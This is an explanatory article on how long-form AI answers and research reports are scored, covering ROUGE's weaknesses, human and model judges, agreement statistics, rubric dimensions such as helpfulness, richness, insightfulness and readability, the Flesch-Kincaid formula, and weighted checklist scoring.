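# Rubric-based evaluation of long-form answers: helpfulness, richness, insightfulness and readability

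## Why are long answers scored with rubrics?

Rubric-based evaluation means grading text against a written list of qualities or requirements. The method comes from schools and universities, where teachers use it to mark essays, and since about 2023 AI researchers have applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They need it most for questions that have no single correct answer. A program can easily check whether a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia. But if the question is whether a mid-sized city should replace its diesel buses with electric ones, there is no one text to check the reply against, because two good answers may differ in length, in the evidence they use and even in what they recommend.

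A long-form answer is a response of a paragraph or more to an open question. The longest are research reports, which can exceed 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The systems that write these reports first search many sources, which they usually cite. According to *Deep Research*, a survey of such systems by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), researchers check short answers by exact matching, but they check reports for factual accuracy, verified citations, coherent structure and coverage of the key points.

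There is less agreement on where "long-form" begins. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a collection of 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, lists six earlier definitions that differ. Some depend on the length of the answer, others on whether the question calls for an explanation. The paper's own definition covers questions with a single information need that takes several sentences of explanation or reasoning to meet, and it excludes requests for opinions and recommendations. The five people who helped develop this definition still agreed only moderately when they applied it to harder questions. The bus question would be a borderline case because it asks for a recommendation. The wider definition is more useful for research reports, because policy briefs and market analyses are among their most common uses.

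### Comparing words with a reference answer

The first automatic scores for long answers came from translation and summarisation. A researcher collects human-written reference answers, and a program measures how much wording the generated answer shares with them. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced the best-known family of such scores for summaries, which count the words, word sequences and word pairs that two texts have in common. ROUGE-N counts shared runs of N words. ROUGE-L, the version that matters most here, uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) explains that the score combines recall (the length of that series as a share of the reference) with precision (its length as a share of the generated answer).

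ROUGE-L can score a sentence that contradicts the reference higher than one that paraphrases it. In an invented example, the reference is "electric buses cost less to run". The paraphrase "electric buses are cheaper to operate" shares three of its six words with the reference, in the same order, and scores 0.50. The sentence "electric buses cost more to run" means the opposite, but it shares five of its six words and scores 0.83.

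*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) showed how badly this works on real long answers. The paper used ELI5, a dataset of about 270,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask things like how jellyfish function without brains. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer built a system that reached the top of the public leaderboard, then examined how meaningful its score was. Their ROUGE-L figures on the validation questions (on a scale of 0 to 100) included the following.

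| Text scored against the human answers | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier question-answering system | 16.1 |
| The answer to a random, unrelated question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, against the other human answers | 21.2 |
| The new system of Krishna and colleagues | 24.4 |

Copying out the question, which answers nothing, scored higher than both earlier systems, though on the separate test questions it beat RAG and fell just short of BART + DPR. At the top of the table, a system outscored people. Yet when volunteers chose between that system's answers and the longest human ones, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with the rest ties. The score therefore ranked the two kinds of answer in the wrong order, probably in part because Reddit users can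 read the answers already posted and may avoid repeating them, which would lower the human score. Krishna and colleagues mention this explanation themselves.

Length also affected the scores. Cutting the system's answers to their first tenth, about 18 tokens, lowered ROUGE-L from 24.4 to 17.4. Repeating that tenth until it filled the original length raised the score only to 18.2, so longer answers gained mostly by adding new words that happened to match the reference answers.

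A high score also didn't show that the system had used its sources. It was meant to draw on Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question, but when the researchers replaced these with random passages, ROUGE-L only fell from 24.4 to 24.2. Volunteers also had trouble telling the two sets of answers apart, which suggests that the problem was the system rather than the metric. The system was not using the retrieved passages, and it could do without them because at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data.

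The systems of 2021 are long obsolete, but the fault in the measurement does not depend on them. It comes from the number of different good answers that an open question allows. Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, compared pairs of human answers to the same question. On ELI5, where answers average 103 words, the overlap was a mere 16.9 ROUGE-L. On their own dataset it was 49.6. Their questions are ambiguous factual ones, such as who ruled France in 1830, and a good answer has to contain a known set of facts. (Their writers also worked from a shared list of those facts, which pushes the figure up.)

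A recent exception supports this explanation. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on German law exams, where a solution can exceed 2,000 words. ROUGE scores tracked the rubric scores fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation, 0 none). German exam solutions follow a fixed four-step scheme and cite the same statutes, so good ones have similar wording. Word overlap can therefore work for long answers, but it fails when a question leaves the writer a lot of freedom, as the bus question does.

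Later metrics such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of meaning instead of words. This helps them recognise paraphrases, but not sound answers that make different points from the reference. On the German exams, BERTScore did worse than ROUGE, with a correlation of 0.48. By July 2026, *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark for financial reports, described the evaluation of long research answers as moving away from overlap scores towards fine-grained criteria.

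### Asking people instead

The alternative is to have people read the answers, which Krishna and colleagues recommended. But their volunteers, mostly graduate students in computer science, said in interviews that they often did not know enough about subjects such as history, politics and biology to tell whether a technical answer was correct, even with Wikipedia. They also found the answers tiring to judge. Each pair took two minutes on average, and the hardest answers were right in one part and contradictory or repetitive in another. Machine and human answers were often equally fluent, and the volunteers could tell them apart only when one drifted off topic.

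The same study also compared two settings of its system, one of which chose words more cautiously than the other. Volunteers preferred the cautious setting by 41% to 30% when asked which answer dealt with the question better, but preferred the freer setting by 50% to 27% when asked which was more coherent. A single question about which answer is "better" would have left each volunteer to decide how much relevance and coherence count, and readers of the results couldn't have known how each one decided.

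### Rubrics, raters and judges

A rubric puts those private decisions in writing, as a set of dimensions or criteria for scoring an answer, with scales and weights. A dimension is one broad quality, such as readability. A criterion is narrower, and *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) defines it as a statement of one property that an ideal answer would have, which a checker can mark as met or not met. For the bus question, a criterion might be "The answer compares the purchase price of electric buses with their running costs."

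In their survey of rubrics for language models, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to educational measurement and borrow its terms for how finely a rubric divides quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall grade, an analytic rubric scores each dimension separately, and an atomic rubric consists entirely of yes-or-no criteria. Chen and colleagues regard holistic rubrics as a precursor of rubric-based evaluation because they are not a fully structured set of criteria. They also want the parts of a rubric to be independent of one another and to give the same result when different people check them. This is realistic for a criterion about bus prices but demanding for a quality like insightfulness.

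A rater is a person who scores or compares answers, and a judge is a language model that does the same. Both can use pointwise scoring, which rates each answer on its own, or pairwise comparison, which picks the better of two answers to the same question. Most early work with judges used one of these methods with a general impression of quality. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), separate verdicts on each criterion have since become more common, partly because each question can then have its own criteria. A rubric shortens the decisions that tired the ELI5 volunteers, but it supplies knowledge that a rater lacks only if an expert has written the necessary facts into the criteria.

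Suppose two systems have answered the bus question. Answer A is long, dense and analytical, while Answer B is short and clear. A rater scores both out of 10 on four dimensions: helpfulness (how well the answer meets the need behind the question), richness (how much relevant information it contains), insightfulness (how much sound analysis it adds to the facts it collects) and readability (how easily the intended reader can follow it).

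| Dimension (invented scores) | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 7 | 8 |
| Richness | 9 | 5 |
| Insightfulness | 8 | 6 |
| Readability | 4 | 9 |

The unweighted average is 7 for both, so an overall grade could make two very different answers look alike. Which one a reader prefers depends on how much weight each dimension gets, and a transport engineer and a city councillor with ten minutes to spare might reasonably choose differently. The rater also scored B higher on helpfulness, although A contains more information and better analysis. Another rater might not, which raises the question of how to measure agreement between raters.

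### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters, or a rater and a judge, give the same verdict. It is easy to understand and easy to overrate, because two people who decided by tossing coins would also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters check 100 answers against one yes-or-no criterion. Each says yes to half of the answers, and they agree on 70. By chance, both would say yes in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both would say no in another 25%, so the expected agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than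 chance.

The expected agreement depends on how often each rater uses each verdict, so the same percentage agreement can give very different kappas. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the example of two obstetricians who agree on 17 of 20 fetal heart traces, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. They would agree on 52% by chance, so kappa is 0.69. If two observers each called 90% of a large set normal, they would agree on 82% by chance, and the same 85% would give a kappa of only 0.17. For model judges, the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a gap of four points more heavily than a gap of one.

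Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of items, from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). Spearman's coefficient replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. Kendall's is the number of pairs of items that the two rankings order alike minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs when there are no ties. If human raters rank four systems W, X, Y, Z and a judge ranks them X, W, Y, Z, five of the six pairs match and one does not, so Kendall's coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's is 0.80 for the same rankings, so a reader comparing studies has to check which coefficient each one used.

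Neither rank correlation measures differences in severity. If a rater scores three answers 4, 6 and 8 and a judge scores them 2, 4 and 6, both correlations are 1 but percentage agreement is zero. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of model judges, adds kappa to ordinary correlation for this reason.

The intraclass correlation is another way to deal with this problem. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes it as the variance of interest, here the real differences among answers, divided by the total variance in the scores. Below 0.5, unwanted variance exceeds the variance of interest, and many researchers regard values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good. Two versions are common. The consistency version leaves out any constant gap between scorers, so the rater and the judge above would get 1. The absolute-agreement version counts that gap as unwanted variance.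 In that example, the variance among answers is 4 and the variance between the two scorers is 2, which gives 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67.

A measure can rank systems well and still be a poor guide to which of two answers is better. Answer-level agreement concerns individual answers, while system-level agreement concerns the ranking of systems after averaging over many answers, which largely cancels random errors. On one set of German law exams, BERTScore had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rubric scores of individual solutions, but Nagl and colleagues found that it ranked the 12 systems much as the rubric did, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.83.

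No value of these statistics is enough on its own to show that a judge is reliable, because people disagree too. The usual practice is to compute the same statistic between human annotators and call the judge reliable if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does this with five expert annotators.

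## What do helpfulness, richness, insightfulness and readability mean?

People who write rubrics often mean different things by insightfulness, and raters can agree about it only if they share a definition. For instance, practical advice earns credit as helpfulness in one benchmark, as depth in another and as insight in a third. Readers can learn little from a score of 7 for "insight" unless they know how the rubric defines it.

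### Five schemes compared

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) built *DEER*, the most detailed of the five schemes in the table below. They collected 80 existing standards for writing and reviewing reports, such as the rules for reporting clinical trials, and a panel of experts merged these into one list. The version from ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, has 7 dimensions, 25 subdimensions and 101 rubric items, and the same items apply to every report.

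*DRACO* (2026), from the search company Perplexity, has a separate rubric for each of its 100 tasks, with about 39 criteria on average. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepResearch-ReportEval, a benchmark in which a judge scores five qualities from 0 to 4 and then checks repetition and factual support in separate steps. The other two schemes serve business users. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that analyse company data and write up the results. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored reports that prepare Salesforce's sales staff for customer meetings.

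| Scheme | Helpfulness | Richness | Insightfulness | Readability | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DEER* | Helpfulness and Scope, within Request Fulfillment | Completeness; Information Sufficiency | Analytical Soundness | Structural Coherence; Format & Style, which includes Readability | Information Integrity |
| *DRACO* | No dimension of its own; "actionable guidance" counts as Breadth and Depth | Breadth and Depth of Analysis | Breadth and Depth of Analysis | Part of Presentation Quality | Factual Accuracy |
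| DeepResearch-ReportEval, Fan and colleagues | None; Overall Quality is the nearest | Comprehensiveness | Insightfulness | Coherence; Clarity | Factuality, meaning support from the cited source |
| DAComp, Lei and colleagues | None | Completeness | Insightfulness; Analytical Depth | Readability | Accuracy |
| Salesforce, Choubey and colleagues | High Actionability Answers | Coverage; Internal Information Richness | High Actionability Answers again | Readability, in five parts | Five checks inside Internal Information Richness |

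Some dimensions fit no column, such as DEER's Ethics & Compliance and DAComp's Visualization. Only DEER scores helpfulness by that name, as one of 25 subdimensions. The schemes also differ in how they separate richness from insightfulness. DRACO puts both under one heading, so a low score could come from missing facts or weak analysis, and a reader has to check the individual criteria to find out which. DAComp, by contrast, separates insightfulness from analytical depth.

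### Helpfulness

For Han and colleagues, a helpful report advances the user's goal with information that is specific, practical and ready to use. For the bus question, such a report would give a recommendation for a city of that size, name the conditions that would change it, and suggest what to do first. They also score scope, which covers whether the report states its assumptions and what it leaves out. Readers need to know these limits to tell whether the advice applies to their own city, but deep research systems did particularly badly on scope.

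Several benchmarks score instruction following instead. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) defines it as how precisely a report follows the task's explicit requirements. This is easier to check but narrower. For example, a city councillor may not think to ask whether the depot's grid connection can charge forty buses at once. An answer that omits this has followed its instructions but could still lead the city into an expensive mistake.

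*LongRM* (2025) uses "helpfulness" in a third sense. It scores answers about long documents from 0 to 10, based on correctness, logic and detail. A correct answer that shows full understanding of the question gets only an 8 if some of its explanations lack detail. This scale is closer to a mixture of accuracy and richness, and it would penalise a short, correct reply even if the councillor had only ten minutes to read it.

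People most often confuse how helpful an answer is with how much they like it. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) compared the plans that users preferred with the plans that actually helped them complete a task. In one arithmetic problem, most users preferred the plan that followed the familiar advice to sum before dividing. Users reached the right answer 30% of the time with that plan and every time with the other one. In another case, users preferred a plan that needed a single web search. When one user tried it, the search led to an irrelevant page, while the other plan, which used two smaller searches, gave perfect accuracy. These selected examples don't show how often preference misleads, but they show that some faults appear only when a person acts on the answer. Raters of research reports almost never act on them, so at best they score how helpful they expect the report to be.

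An "overall quality" score doesn't solve this. In Fan and colleagues' results, Google's Gemini system scored higher than OpenAI's on comprehensiveness, clarity and insightfulness, but lower on coherence. Yet Gemini's overall score was 2.93, below OpenAI's 3.28 and below each of its own scores on those four qualities. This may be because Gemini's reports were the longest and most repetitive of the four systems, but the overall score alone isn't enough to tell.

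### Richness

Few benchmarks use the word "richness" for the amount of relevant information in an answer. *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does, and defines it as sufficient relevant and specific information. Its example is a report on air pollution that describes the main pollutants, their sources, their health effects and what can be done about them.

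Comprehensiveness, completeness and coverage are more common names than richness, but they emphasize the range of topics more than the detail within each one. Fan and colleagues, for example, look for complete coverage without major omissions, although they also mark down superficial treatment of important subtopics. An answer about buses that spends one sentence each on purchase prices, running costs, charging, routes and emissions has good coverage but little richness.

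Choubey and colleagues measure coverage with 124 questions that a sales report should answer. They began with 173 candidates drawn from domain experts, company data and a model's analysis of existing AI reports. They kept only the questions that all three experienced account executives labelled relevant, then added the executives' own suggestions to reach 124. A judge scores the answer to each question from 1 to 5. Broad themes with no detail about the customer earn a 2, while a 5 requires names, numbers and timelines that a salesperson could use in the meeting, so a report can't score well just by mentioning everything. The drawback is that the questions fit only this kind of report.

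The most common mistake is to treat richness as length. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) uses a "Breadth and Depth" scale that runs from "minimal information" to broad and deep content "with a lot of information". Even on its clarity scale, language should be "rich in detail". A separate dimension covers relevance, but on these two scales any added detail can raise the score, even if the reader has no use for it.

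The figures from Fan and colleagues show how the two come apart. They had four commercial systems answer the same 100 queries.

| System | Average length in tokens | Comprehensiveness (0–4) | Freedom from repetition (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.16 | 3.71 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.80 | 3.50 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.57 | 3.52 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.65 | 3.15 |

The very short reports covered less. Among the other three systems, though, the shortest reports scored highest on comprehensiveness, and the longest repeated themselves most. The judge scores repetition separately, by comparing paragraphs two at a time, because judges often miss repetition when they read a whole report at once. Qwen's lead calls for some caution because several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and they tuned the judge's instructions on Qwen reports.

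Richness can also vary when length hardly matters. Gong and colleagues had 80 students research topics in pairs and then write individual reports of at least 500 words in ten minutes. Reports written after an ordinary Google search averaged 4.56 out of 7 for richness, while those written with a chatbot that had no web access averaged 4.21. The researchers attribute this small difference partly to the chatbot's brief replies, which gave students fewer specifics than a web page would.

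### Insightfulness

Researchers differ over how much sound analysis an answer should add to the facts it collects. Gong and colleagues set a modest standard, which they call "synthesis" and which tests whether a report connects its facts into an explanation or just lists them. The standard in *DeepResearchGym* (2025) is analytical nuance and depth of reasoning. *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) sets a higher standard, instructing the judge that excellent reports offer original synthesis, point out less obvious connections or reframe the topic. The instructions also state that "practical applicability is paramount" and that an answer with vague suggestions cannot score above 8. Much of what Han and colleagues would count as helpfulness counts as insight under these instructions.

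In the Salesforce scheme, Choubey and colleagues measure "insight depth" by High Actionability Answers, the percentage of the 124 questions on which a report scores 4 or 5. Suppose one report scores 3 on every question, while another scores 5 on half of them and 1 on the rest. Both have an average coverage of 3, but the first gets 0% on this measure and the second gets 50%. The measure therefore counts only thorough answers, which a salesperson will care about. But a list of names, budgets and dates can earn a 5 with no reasoning, so it seems closer to a strict measure of richness and helpfulness than to one of insight.

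Real analysis in the bus answer could work out how long an electric bus takes to pay for itself. Suppose it costs $200,000 more than a diesel bus and saves $0.40 per kilometre (both figures invented). It then pays for itself after 500,000 kilometres, which takes ten years on a busy route of 50,000 kilometres a year and almost seventeen on a quiet route of 30,000. Seventeen years is too long if buses last fourteen, so the city should start with its busy routes. The answer has combined ordinary facts into a conclusion that the councillor can use and check.

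A confident tone is easy to mistake for insight. For example, "the decisive factor is undoubtedly total cost of ownership" sounds like analysis but contains none. Loose wording in a rubric makes this mistake easier. *DR. BENCH* (2025), a benchmark with 48 yes-or-no items for reports on any topic, includes an item on whether the report ends with "insightful perspectives or calls to action", which a rousing final paragraph could satisfy.

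### Depth of reasoning and novelty of viewpoint

Many definitions of insightfulness combine two separate qualities, depth of analysis and novelty. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* defines insight as "analytical depth and the novelty of viewpoints". *DR. BENCH* has a dimension called "originality & insight", and its checklist gives two points for a unique perspective or analytical framework and two for a deep understanding of complex issues. Han and colleagues leave novelty out of Analytical Soundness, which covers correct calculations, stated assumptions, arguments without gaps and persuasive responses to counter-arguments.

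The break-even calculation above has depth but no novelty, since any transport planner would do it. A proposal to replace the buses with cable cars might be novel but have no serious reasoning behind it. A rubric that gives one score for both qualities can't distinguish these answers, and the difference is important to a city about to spend public money.

The two qualities also have to be scored differently. A careful reader can check much of the reasoning from the page by asking whether the steps follow and whether the assumptions are stated. Non-specialists can still miss subtle gaps in an argument, which is why Han and colleagues gave their judges guidance from experts. Nobody can establish novelty from the answer alone, because it depends on what others have already written. For example, an idea that is new to the councillor may be standard in textbooks on public transport.

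The evidence so far on whether model judges can assess novelty is discouraging, despite the amount of text they are trained on. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 computer science papers and had models write alternatives from the same background literature. Model judges scored each question for originality, non-obviousness and how well it addressed a gap in earlier work. They rated the models' questions as highly novel, and preferred them even more strongly when comparing them side by side with the published ones. Experts in the field came to the opposite conclusion, finding many of the models' questions narrow or tied too closely to a single source.

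The scoring gave the models an advantage by comparing the best of five generated questions with one published question. That could raise the models' win rate, but it doesn't explain why experts and judges disagreed when they compared the same questions. Narrowness may help explain the disagreement, because when the researchers had judges score it directly, the results were consistent with the experts' views on non-obviousness. The judges could partly detect narrowness when asked about it, but had missed it when comparing questions.

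Giving the judge the relevant literature does not fix the problem. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) gave models a scoring rubric and the related work for each research idea. The models still mostly chose levels 3 and 4 on a five-level scale, and they avoided calling an idea "not novel". *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six models as judges and found that small changes in the prompt shifted their accuracy, while searching the literature and reasoning for longer helped only to a limited extent.

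All three studies concern short research ideas or questions. The questions from Sinhahajari and colleagues average 25 words. A viewpoint spread over a 10,000-token report is probably harder to assess, though none of these studies tested that. Judging novelty requires knowledge of the field, but that knowledge does not seem to be enough for current model judges. A judge has a better chance of assessing insightfulness if the rubric limits it to depth of reasoning.

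### Readability

*Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), which describes a shared competition for evaluation methods, defines readability as clarity, fluency and ease of understanding. The organisers treat it as subjective and leave it entirely to human annotators. They class insight among the "relatively objective" dimensions, which is surprising given the difficulty of judging novelty. For these dimensions, people review and correct preliminary scores.

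Definitions of readability differ in their details. The AEOLLM-2 annotators consider logical structure, presentation and "bias checking", although a biased report can be very easy to read. Han and colleagues ask whether subheadings, simple explanations and examples guide the reader through complex content. Choubey and colleagues average five scores, for structure, fluency, complexity of words and sentences, cohesion, and formatting. To do well on most of these definitions, the bus answer would state its recommendation early, explain a term like "depot charging" when it first appears, and keep each paragraph to one point.

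Formatting is the most visible part of readability, and a rubric can focus on it at the expense of the other parts. *WinSyn* (2026), a method for evaluating answers to workplace questions, scores readability on clarity, structure and ease of parsing, and has the judge consider whether lists, links and tables are easy to scan. The general checklist of *DR. BENCH* uses the word "readable" once, in an item about a clean and consistent layout. Four other items concern lists and the correct use of Markdown, a simple code for headings and tables. Headings help people find their way around a long report, but they don't make a paragraph easier to understand when it relies on a term the reader doesn't know.

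A high readability score also doesn't guarantee good content. In the Salesforce study, GPT-4.1 with a web search tool scored 3.92 out of 5 for readability, while the researchers' best-performing system scored 3.70. But GPT-4.1's reports answered almost none of the salespeople's questions and scored only 1.44 out of 5 for coverage, compared with 4.31 for the researchers' system.

### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

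Long before language models, researchers estimated readability with formulas. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 1975, which gives the approximate American school grade that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level uses sentence length as a proxy for difficult grammar and word length as a proxy for difficult vocabulary. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.7 − 15.59, or about 12.3, which corresponds to the end of secondary school. A text with 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word scores about 5.6. According to *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025), researchers fitted the coefficients of such formulas to data on how well native English speakers understood what they read.

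The formula contains only those two averages, so the grade would stay the same if the sentences of a report were put in random order or the words within each sentence were scrambled. Short words can also be technical. "The put caps the loss on the stock at the strike" has eleven words of one syllable and gets a grade of 0.5, below the level of a seven-year-old, but it means nothing to a reader who doesn't know about options trading.

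Adding definitions makes the grade worse, even when the reader needs them. In a text with 15-word sentences, adding five words of explanation to each one raises the grade by almost two if the syllables per word stay the same. The formula also has no term for the reader, so the engineer and the councillor get the same number. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), a survey, advises caution with these formulas because they can produce inaccurate or misleading results.

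Another problem is that a text's Flesch-Kincaid grade depends on its subject matter. *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (2026) examines the formula under topic models, which treat a text as a mixture of topics, each with its own characteristic words. In these models, the mixture of topics alone determines the grade of a long text. Real authors have more control over their sentences than the models allow, but a report on municipal electrification can't avoid long words, however well it explains them.

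*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) tested eight readability metrics for plain-language summaries and found that most, including Flesch-Kincaid, correlated poorly with human judgements. The best language model reached a correlation of 0.56, and models were better at recognising how much background knowledge a text requires. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) likewise found that model-based metrics did better than formulas across five datasets, with correlations of up to 0.73. Its results also suggest that a metric's name can be misleading. A model trained to rate "readability" had correlations between −0.17 and 0.14 with human judgements, while a related model that rates "professionalism", or how much expertise a text demands, was among the best.

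The formula remains in use because it is easy to compute and gives the same result every time. *ExecRubrics* (2026), which turns rubrics into computer programs, includes it in a rubric for medical answers and tries to account for the reader, which the formula does not do. The program searches the question for phrases such as "explain simply" or "as a nurse" to work out whether the person asking is a layperson or a professional, so it helps only when people include such clues.

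### Where factual accuracy belongs

Of the four working definitions, only that of insightfulness requires an answer to be true, and only through the word "sound". A rater who doesn't know the subject could reasonably give a false answer high marks for richness and readability, because an invented battery price is as specific as a real one and fits as neatly into a table. This is why most schemes score accuracy separately, and some give it most of the weight. In *DRACO*, 20.5 of the 39.3 criteria per task concern factual accuracy, against 8.6 for breadth and depth and 5.6 for presentation. In the rubrics of Lei and colleagues, accuracy accounts for 66% of the items, insightfulness for 20% and completeness for 14%.

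The Salesforce scheme has no accuracy dimension. Its nearest equivalent is five yes-or-no checks, such as whether the report correctly identifies the Salesforce products a customer already owns. Together, these checks make up 20 of the 100 points for Internal Information Richness.

"Factuality" can also mean only that the cited source supports a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Fan and colleagues check whether each claim's source supports it fully, partly or not at all, so a claim that accurately repeats an error in its source gets full marks. Even by this weaker standard, only 55% of the claim-source pairs in Gemini's reports showed full support, although the reports scored highest of the four systems on clarity and second-highest on comprehensiveness.

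Han and colleagues also check claims that have no citation of their own by tracing them to a source earlier in the report. The results on the *DEER* conference slides differ sharply between GPT-5.2, which reasoned at length but could not search the web, and OpenAI's deep research system, which could. All scores are out of 10.

| Dimension | GPT-5.2 without web search | OpenAI deep research |
|---|---|---|
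| Request fulfilment | 5.54 | 4.79 |
| Analytical soundness | 6.21 | 5.33 |
| Structural coherence | 7.20 | 6.49 |
| Format and style | 8.02 | 7.51 |
| Information integrity | 2.11 | 6.97 |

The model without web search scored higher on all four dimensions of content and writing but far lower on integrity, which measures whether reliable sources support the claims. The low integrity score means that a reader would have to check most of the claims independently. It does not prove that they are false, because a model that can't search has few sources to offer even for true claims.

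## How does a rubric become a score?

A rater who gives an answer 9 out of 10 for richness has to decide why it deserves a 9 and not an 8. Rubrics usually help with either a fixed scale or a weighted checklist. A fixed scale describes each level of a dimension in words and applies to every question. A weighted checklist contains criteria written for one question, and the rater marks each as met or unmet.

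For the bus question, a fixed scale might reserve a 9 for answers that cover nearly every relevant topic with specific figures. A checklist would name the topics in criteria such as "gives the cost of a depot charger" and "states how far the buses run on one charge in winter". The scale takes less work because researchers write it only once, but two raters may disagree about what counts as nearly every topic. Raters are less likely to disagree when they use the checklist, but someone has to write a new one for each question, and an answer gets no credit for a good point that the writer didn't foresee.

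*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared broad and specific criteria on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Model judges were best at telling a physician's answer from a deliberately bad one when they used criteria written for the particular question. When they used five broad criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, they often marked both answers as satisfactory, which produced ties. However, the test favoured specific criteria. A model had written the bad answers to satisfy criteria for unrelated questions, so they were likely to lack what the question-specific criteria covered.

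A fixed scale also has to be consistent, but the published readability prompt of *WinSyn*, the method for workplace questions, contains two different ranges. The instruction is to score readability from 0 to 5, while the descriptions of the scores run from 0 for "incomprehensible" to 1 for "exceptionally clear and well organized", in steps of 0.2. A judge could therefore give a very clear answer either a 5 or a 1, depending on which range it uses.

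Readability makes up a tenth of WinSyn's final score, which should not exceed 1. An excellent answer would add 0.5 to that total if the judge scored it 5, but 0.1 if the judge scored it 1. The published totals add up only if readability was counted on a scale from 0 to 1, so either the judge followed the descriptions or the researchers divided its scores by five. Dividing by five would not help if the judge had switched between the two scales, because a score of 1 would then mean "excellent" for some answers and "poor" for others.

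### Weighted coverage

The usual score for a checklist is weighted coverage, the points an answer earns as a share of the positive points available:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) over all criteria / sum of the positive weights

Each verdict is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each verdict by a weight from −5 to +5, adds the results, and divides the total by the sum of the positive weights. Negative weights are for faults such as factual errors, irrelevant material or wordiness. An answer that meets every positive criterion and commits no fault therefore scores 1.

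| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the purchase price of electric buses with their running costs | +5 | Met | Met |
| Works out how long an electric bus takes to pay for itself | +4 | Met | Unmet |
| Recommends which routes to convert first | +3 | Met | Met |
| Gives battery prices without a source | −4 | Met | Unmet |

Answer A earns 5 + 4 + 3 − 4 = 8 of the 12 positive points, or 0.67. Answer B gets the same score with 5 + 3 = 8 points, because it misses the 4 points for a break-even calculation but avoids the 4-point penalty for unsourced prices. An answer that only quoted unsourced prices would score −4/12, or −0.33.

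Sharma and colleagues also allow a verdict of 0.5 for a criterion that an answer partly meets. In their example, the question is whether social media has done society more good than harm. The response meets a criterion worth +5 by covering at least five areas of society, misses one worth +3 by not mentioning any regulation, and partly meets one worth −4 by making some sweeping claims about mental health without citations. With partial credit, it earns 5 − 2 = 3 of 8 points, or 0.38. If every partial verdict becomes "unmet", it earns 5 of 8, or 0.63, because the penalty no longer applies. Removing partial credit can therefore raise a response's score, although it lowered the average score of every system they tested.

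### How ResearchRubrics was built

Sharma and colleagues wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 questions on subjects from history to consumer advice. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or over an hour per criterion and about 28 hours per question. One person drafted a question and its rubric, a second sent it back for changes until satisfied, and a third independently did the final review. None of them used a language model to write criteria. The researchers call these people experts, meaning that they had a strong background in science or engineering and were skilled at designing tasks. They worked on subjects they knew but were not necessarily specialists in them.

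The paper gives an example of how the reviews improve a criterion. The first draft was "Did it talk about different stuff like politics?" The final version requires at least five areas of society and lists examples. Two raters could easily disagree about the draft, but applying the final version is mostly a matter of counting.

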